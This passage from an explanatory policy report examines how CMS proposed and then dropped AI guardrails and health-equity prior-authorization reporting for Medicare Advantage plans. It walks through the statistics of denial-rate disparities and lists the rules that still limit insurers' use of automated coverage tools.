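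Under the AI guardrail proposal, CMS could have argued that earlier reviews for poorer patients with the same needs did not preserve equitable access. The proposal's third compliance example also fits this case, since predicted days of care are a form of expected utilization. But CMS tied that example to violations of section 1852(b) and 42 CFR 422.110(a), which concern health status, so the plan would have had a reasonable defense.

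The larger problem is that the bias could easily go unnoticed. Someone would have to compare the predicted stays with the care patients actually needed, separately for richer and poorer neighborhoods, and the proposal did not require this. CMS's other proposal would have required separate denial rates for nursing facility care, which might at least have given someone a reason to check for bias.

### Separate figures for each item and service

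In November 2024, CMS proposed requiring a separate set of figures for each covered item and service, while keeping the same eight metrics and two groups of enrollees. Commenters on the April 2024 rule had warned that a single total for all services could let plans hide disparities. CMS had agreed that more detail would help but wanted baseline data first.

A single total can hide differences between groups. In a hypothetical plan, enrollees with social risk factors and those without each make 1,000 requests, but those with social risk factors request far less rehabilitation.

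| | With social risk factors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging requests denied | 45 of 900 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |
| Rehabilitation requests denied | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| All requests denied | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) |

Under the 2024 rule, this plan would report 8.5 percent for both groups and appear to treat them alike. The proposed version would show that the plan denies rehabilitation more than three times as often to enrollees with risk factors. The totals match only because rehabilitation makes up a tenth of one group's requests and half of the other's. The two-proportion test used earlier for CDPHP gives a z of about 6.9 for the rehabilitation gap, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

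Separate figures would also make it easier to notice a biased tool that affects only one service, because requests for other services would no longer dilute its effect. But a gap within one service would still need investigation, because "rehabilitation" could include both a few therapy visits and a month in a specialized hospital, and the two groups might request them in different proportions. The proposal also kept the results as percentages, without the number of requests. A reader would see the 40 percent and the 12 percent, but not that one group had requested rehabilitation only a fifth as often.

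### The problem of small numbers

When the data is split by service, each percentage is based on fewer requests. In an example Humana based on its own plan-level analysis, a plan denies 1 of 3 requests from enrollees with risk factors (33 percent) and 5 of 75 from other enrollees (7 percent). If the plan denied 7 percent of requests from both groups on average, it would still deny at least one of any three requests about a fifth of the time, so the gap is very weak evidence of unequal treatment.

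Humana asked CMS to suppress the percentage for a service when either group had made 30 requests or fewer. This would remove the least reliable percentages, but would leave some plans with little to report. WellSense's New Hampshire plan received only 98 standard requests in 2024 from enrollees without risk factors, so at most three services could have passed the threshold. Samples just above the threshold would also be small. A plan with 31 requests and a true denial rate of 10 percent could easily report anything from 3 to 19 percent.

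The eight metrics produce 10 figures for each of the two groups, because the two metrics on decision times require both an average and a median. A large plan that required authorization for 500 services would have to publish 10,000 figures instead of 20. If it tested 100 of those services for a difference in denial rates, it should expect about five statistically significant gaps at the 5% level even if it treated both groups identically.

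CMS asked for other ways to group services. One option, which the proposal did not mention, would be to adjust the totals so that both groups have the same mix of services. In the invented plan, imaging accounts for 70 percent of all requests and rehabilitation for 30 percent. With that mix, the overall denial rate would be 15.5 percent for enrollees with risk factors and 7.1 percent for the others. A single adjusted rate for each group would have revealed the problem without thousands of extra figures, but it would not have shown which service was responsible.

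All of these approaches need an agreed list of services. CMS did not specify whether an "item or service" meant a single billing code or a broader category such as imaging. Humana found no CMS guidance on this and asked for a list, because plans that divided their services differently could not be compared. It also argued that comparing percentages was not a valid statistical method. Percentages alone are not enough, but publishing the number of requests as well would have let readers test the differences.

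### Privacy, summaries and mental health

CMS did not expect the percentages to threaten anyone's privacy, but it considered letting plans withhold figures based on very few people. If only one enrollee in a group requested a rare treatment, a denial rate of 100 percent would reveal that the plan had denied that person's request.

Plans would also have had to write an executive summary with the main results and any context needed to understand them, without misrepresenting the findings. CMS had thought a summary unnecessary when each plan reported only totals.

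Humana worried that a short summary would still mislead people. It said that someone might avoid a plan after seeing that the plan denied 5 percent of requests for nursing facility and inpatient rehabilitation care, even though Humana decides these requests using Medicare's own criteria. It also predicted that plans would add data to defend their decisions, making the reports harder to compare and harder for ordinary readers to follow. Humana asked CMS for a sample format.

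CMS was also considering whether to count a mental health or substance use disorder diagnosis as a social risk factor. Humana pointed out that plans usually learn of a diagnosis from a claim, which may arrive after the reporting period has ended. They would then have to keep moving people between the two groups and recalculating the results. Humana asked CMS to supply the information in the enrollment files CMS already sends to plans.

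### Responses from hospitals, clinicians and insurers

Hospitals broadly supported the proposed rule. The American Hospital Association (AHA) welcomed what it called "important guardrails on insurer use of artificial intelligence." AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, urged CMS to finalize the AI guardrails and asked for plan-level prior authorization metrics. America's Essential Hospitals, which represents hospitals that serve many low-income patients, also supported the AI safeguards, according to *Association Comments on CY 2026 Medicare Advantage Rule* (Animashaun, 2025). The association wanted strong oversight to make sure plans complied with the new prior authorization provisions.

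ACPA, an association of physician advisors, supported CMS's reasons for the AI proposal. Physician advisors are doctors who often handle hospitals' disputes with insurers. ACPA wrote that plans had promoted AI as a way to approve care faster, but that its members were seeing more denials, obstacles and delays. Their reports are useful because they deal with these decisions directly, but the reports can't establish that AI caused the denials or that the denials fell more heavily on disadvantaged patients. Hospitals and doctors also have a financial interest in fewer denials.

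Better Medicare Alliance (2025), a coalition that includes health plans, agreed that AI tools should follow the same rules as people and asked CMS to develop the guardrails with those affected. It generally supported the additional prior authorization metrics, provided that any public report gave beneficiaries enough context to understand them.

The coalition's main request was that CMS not finalize any part of the rule that a statute did not require until the agency had carefully reviewed the proposals. The coalition cited two years of payment cuts and widespread plan closures. It sent its letter on January 27, 2025, a week after President Trump took office. Humana wrote the same day and offered to help the new administration deliver on Trump's promise to cut unnecessary regulations.

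## What did CMS decide in April 2025, and which rules apply now?

CMS issued the contract year 2026 rule on April 4, 2025, under the new administration. It adopted neither the proposed AI guardrails nor the proposal to report health equity figures for each item and service. In June 2025, CMS stopped enforcing the 2024 health equity requirement, and it repealed the requirement in April 2026. The remaining limits on AI in MA coverage decisions come from general rules on coverage, appeals and discrimination.

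### Declined, not deferred

CMS divided the proposals it did not finalize into two groups in the final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes* (2025). It deferred five, including tighter rules on insurers' own coverage criteria, and said it might finalize them later. It said it did "not intend to finalize" three others: the AI guardrails, the expanded health equity analysis, and coverage of anti-obesity drugs. CMS (2025) made the same distinction in its fact sheet, where the words "at this time" apply only to the deferred group.

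The title of the April 2026 rule, *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026), shows that CMS returned to some of the leftover proposals a year later. To adopt AI guardrails, CMS would presumably have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

CMS said it recognized "the broad interest in regulation of AI" and would keep considering whether future rules were appropriate, but it did not commit to issuing any. In its November 2025 proposal, it asked how AI could improve the tools that help beneficiaries make decisions, which is a separate subject from how insurers use AI to decide coverage.

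CMS received about 31,000 comment letters on the November 2024 proposals. It chose not to summarize or answer comments on proposals it was not finalizing, so it never answered Humana's questions about what counted as an automated system and how a plan could prove compliance. CMS also never said whether it considered the AI guardrails unnecessary, unworkable or a low priority.

### Was the deregulation order the reason?

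Executive Order 14192, which President Trump issued on January 31, 2025, aims to reduce what private parties spend on complying with federal regulations. Law firms' accounts differ on its role in CMS's decision. Sidley's *CMS Reverses Course on Certain Medicare Advantage and Part D Proposals* (2025) gives the order as CMS's stated reason for declining both the AI proposal and the expanded analysis. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues CY 2026 MA Part D Rate Announcement* attributes CMS's omissions to it "at least in part." Franco's *CMS Final Rule on CY 2026* (2025), written for Holland & Knight, reports the decision without linking it to the order.

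The text of the rule supports Franco's version. In one paragraph, CMS said it would keep reviewing existing regulations for consistency with the order. It gave four examples, including the yearly health equity analysis it required in 2024. The AI proposal appears in the next paragraph, which begins "We also" and gives no reason. Sidley may have read "also" to mean that the order applied to that paragraph too. The passage is easy to misread because the first paragraph lists the health equity analysis as a requirement under review, and the second mentions a proposal to expand it.

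The order may still have influenced the decision. It would have been odd to expand the health equity analysis while reviewing whether to keep it, and CMS later described declining the expansion as part of its broader regulatory approach. The order is a weaker explanation for dropping the AI guardrails, because CMS had estimated that they would add no burden. Their origin in the Biden administration may have mattered more. Franco notes that the proposal built on that administration's actions on AI, and SGO's *MA Part D Plan Year 2026 final rule summary* (2025), from a society of gynecologic cancer specialists, calls the outcome unsurprising because many of the proposals reflected the administration's priorities.

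### Reactions to the decision

Better Medicare Alliance had asked CMS to hold off on anything not required by statute, and CMS did hold off on these two proposals. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Wall Street and Industry React Favorably to CMS Medicare Advantage Rate Increase* describes a favorable reaction from investors and insurers. But three days after the rule, CMS announced that payments to plans would rise by an average of 5.06 percent in 2026, so the reaction is poor evidence of what insurers thought about AI.

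Critics focused on prior authorization. Patil and Graham wrote in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that CMS had omitted rules that would have prohibited plans from discriminating when they use AI. Existing rules already prohibited much of this discrimination, so the loss was smaller than their description suggests. Enrollees mainly lost a clearer basis for objecting when a tool disadvantages people because they are poor or live in a rural area.

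SGO wrote that many had hoped the new administration would support a policy on AI. CMS left that possibility open in its sentence about future rulemaking, but it gave no date or draft.

### Two weeks before the deadline

On June 16, 2025, CMS sent insurers a memo saying that it would not enforce the health equity requirements "until further notice." The memo covered the committee seat, the analysis and the public posting. The first reports were due on July 1. CMS later said it had received many questions and requests for guidance, and needed a pause to reevaluate the requirements and consider changes.

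The inconsistent denominators in the posted reports show that insurers were confused. CMS could have addressed much of this confusion by issuing the guidance they wanted. The memo did not change the regulation, so insurers were still formally bound by the regulation but had no reason to expect a penalty for ignoring it.

Correa objected in *CMS Suspends New Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Transparency Rules* that the pause took away the first opportunity to compare prior authorization by income, Medicaid eligibility and disability. She cites data in which dually eligible enrollees faced up to twice the denials of other enrollees, despite making fewer requests on average. That gap is much larger than any in the posted reports, where the largest gap against disadvantaged enrollees, at CDPHP, was a denial rate about a quarter higher. Both findings could be accurate, since "up to" describes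 the worst case and the reports came from a few regional insurers.

Correa also lists separate figures for each item and service among the suspended requirements. Those figures were part of the expansion that CMS declined in April, so CMS suspended only the totals in its June memo.

### Why CMS proposed a repeal

In November 2025, CMS proposed to repeal the requirement (*Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 Policy and Technical Changes*, 2025). CMS took comments on the proposal until January 26, 2026.

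As part of its explanation, CMS said it had adopted the requirement in line with a 2021 executive order on racial equity. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in an order that condemned diversity, equity and inclusion programs as a "preferential hierarchy." The revocation explains why CMS's priorities changed, but the criticism fits the health equity analysis poorly, because the analysis compared people by income and disability, not race, and gave nobody preferential treatment.

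CMS also cited the burden of finding an expert, collecting more data and posting the results. The burden was real, particularly for an insurer that had to repeat the analysis for each plan. But insurers already had to calculate nearly the same metrics for all enrollees, so much of the extra work was dividing the data by plan and by social risk factor.

CMS acknowledged that it had changed its mind about the value of the data. In 2024 it had expected the analysis to provide a useful baseline, but it now believed there were more effective ways to get baseline data on prior authorization, including "robust interoperability efforts," meaning systems that let insurers and health care providers exchange data electronically. Such systems could well produce better data on prior authorization overall, but CMS did not explain how they would show whether disadvantaged enrollees fare worse, which was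 the purpose of the analysis.

Finally, CMS cited commenters' objections. Some had doubted that an equity expert would improve anything, that denial rates had much to do with social risk, or that insurers should have to reveal information they considered proprietary. CMS had received these comments before it adopted the requirement in April 2024, so they were not new evidence. CMS also reported complaints that the proposed expansion would be costly and that readers could misinterpret detailed figures from plans of very different sizes. It did not mention that Better Medicare Alliance, whose members include insurers, had given the extra metrics qualified support.

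In its explanation, CMS did not discuss any of the reports that insurers had posted by then, although they were the most direct evidence of whether the analysis worked. Several would have helped CMS's case because they covered too few requests or used the wrong comparison group. But WellSense's staff had found a serious data error through their comparison, and CDPHP's comparison had revealed a gap that deserved a closer look.

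### What the repeal removed

CMS issued the final rule on April 2, 2026. According to RISE's *2027 Medicare Advantage Final Rule is out*, it eliminated all three parts of the requirement: the expert member, the yearly analysis and the public posting. The rule took effect on June 1, 2026, a month before the second round of reports would have been due, and applies to coverage from January 1, 2027.

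In the same rule, CMS abandoned the Health Equity Index reward, by then renamed Excellent Health Outcomes for All, from which it had taken the two social risk factors. It also dropped a 2023 requirement that plans' quality improvement programs include at least one activity to reduce health disparities. Plans may still run such activities or compare denial rates by income, but these rules no longer require either.

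The repeal targeted paragraphs (c)(5), (d)(6) and (d)(7) of 42 CFR 422.137. The UM committee that CMS created in 2023 remains, with its practicing physicians and its yearly review of every prior authorization policy. The committee may change further. In November 2025, CMS sought ideas for later rules, without proposing specific changes, on whether members should still have to come from various clinical specialties and whether to revise the committee's role in the plan's own coverage criteria.

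In November 2025, CMS also proposed rewriting 42 CFR 422.112(a)(8), the paragraph that would have contained the AI guardrails. The proposal would restore the pre-2023 wording, which requires culturally competent services for all enrollees and names only people with limited English or reading skills and those from "diverse cultural and ethnic backgrounds." It would remove the 2023 heading about equitable access and the references to rural areas and persistent poverty.

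CMS argued that this would not reduce anyone's protection, because the longer list only gave examples of a duty owed to every enrollee. It had described the list the same way when adding it in 2023. Neither version mentions automated systems, but the shorter text would make some arguments harder. In the earlier example of a model that predicts shorter nursing facility stays for people from poor neighborhoods, an enrollee's lawyer could no longer cite a regulation that mentions both equitable access and poverty.

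### Limits that still apply to AI

Declining the AI proposal did not change the rules that already governed coverage decisions, whether people or software make them.

| Rule | What it means for a plan that uses AI |
|---|---|
| Medical necessity, 42 CFR 422.101(c) | The plan must decide from the patient's own circumstances, not from a prediction alone |
| Review of denials (2023 rule) | A clinician with relevant expertise must review a case before the plan denies it on medical grounds |
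| Coverage criteria (2023 rule) | In CMS's reading, software may not apply criteria that the plan has not published |
| Contractors, 42 CFR 422.504(i)(1) | The insurer is responsible for work it delegates, including a contractor's use of AI |
| Section 1557, 45 CFR 92.210 | The plan must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by its decision support tools |

The April 2025 rule added protections for hospital patients. One restricts plans from using information gathered after an admission to judge whether the admission was appropriate, which also limits how plans can use software. Suppose a plan approves an admission for a suspected heart attack, and tests the next day rule one out. A program that reviews the complete record afterward might classify the admission as unnecessary because of those test results.

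In the same rule, CMS clarified that a plan's decision during treatment counts as a formal coverage decision, so a patient can appeal if the plan decides halfway through a stay to stop paying. If a doctor or hospital made the request, the plan must notify them as well as the patient. A hospital that knows about the decision can help the patient contest it, including when the plan used a tool to predict when care should end. CMS thought the changes could reduce the number of inpatient stays that plans downgrade to a cheaper category.

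These rules depend on enforcement, and penalties have been small. According to the AHA, a CMS enforcement report described recurring problems with prior authorization, appeals and insurers' oversight of contractors. The penalties totaled about $1.54 million, less than five cents per MA enrollee, and most were for failures in cost-sharing and payment. CMS indicated that it would look more closely at whether plans meet the 2026 deadlines for prior authorization decisions. A plan can meet those deadlines while using a biased tool, and faster automated decisions may make the deadlines easier to meet.

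Congress could also add requirements. Correa describes a bipartisan bill, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, that would put some prior authorization reporting requirements into statute and take first steps toward monitoring AI.

### Can the 2026 disclosures replace the health equity analysis?

The separate 2024 rule required insurers to post their first prior authorization figures by March 31, 2026. They must list the services that need approval and publish approval rates, denial rates and decision times. The figures combine all services and all enrollees in a contract.

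They do not allow a direct comparison by social risk. The overall denial rate is an average of the rates for the two groups:

D = s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₂

Here D is the published denial rate, s is the share of requests that come from enrollees with social risk factors, and d₁ and d₂ are the denial rates for enrollees with and without those factors. Suppose D is 8 percent and s is 30 percent. A plan could deny 8 percent of requests from each group, or 15 percent from enrollees with social risk factors and 5 percent from the others. Both produce the same published rate, and insurers do not have to publish s.

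A researcher who could estimate s might try comparing contracts. Suppose disadvantaged enrollees make 20 percent of the requests in one contract, which has a 6 percent denial rate, and 60 percent in another, which has a 10 percent denial rate. If each group's denial rate were the same in both contracts, it would be 14 percent for disadvantaged enrollees and 4 percent for everyone else. But the published figures would be identical if the first insurer denied 6 percent of each group's requests and the second denied 10 percent. In the health equity reports, denial rates differed far more between insurers than between groups, so the second explanation is at least as plausible.

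A contract that covers only dually eligible people would be more informative, because its figures describe a single disadvantaged group. But comparing it with the insurer's other contracts would repeat The Health Plan's mistake, because those also include people with social risk factors. The disclosures will be useful for comparing insurers once CMS settles how to calculate the metrics, but they can't replace the analysis that CMS repealed.

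### The contract year 2028 proposal

CMS proposed its next set of MA changes on November 20, 2026. *CMS issues Medicare Advantage proposals aimed at boosting competition* (Minemyer, 2026) presents them as an effort to increase competition, while *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) leads with their effect on quality payments. The existing rules on UM committees, prior authorization and coverage decisions still apply in the meantime.
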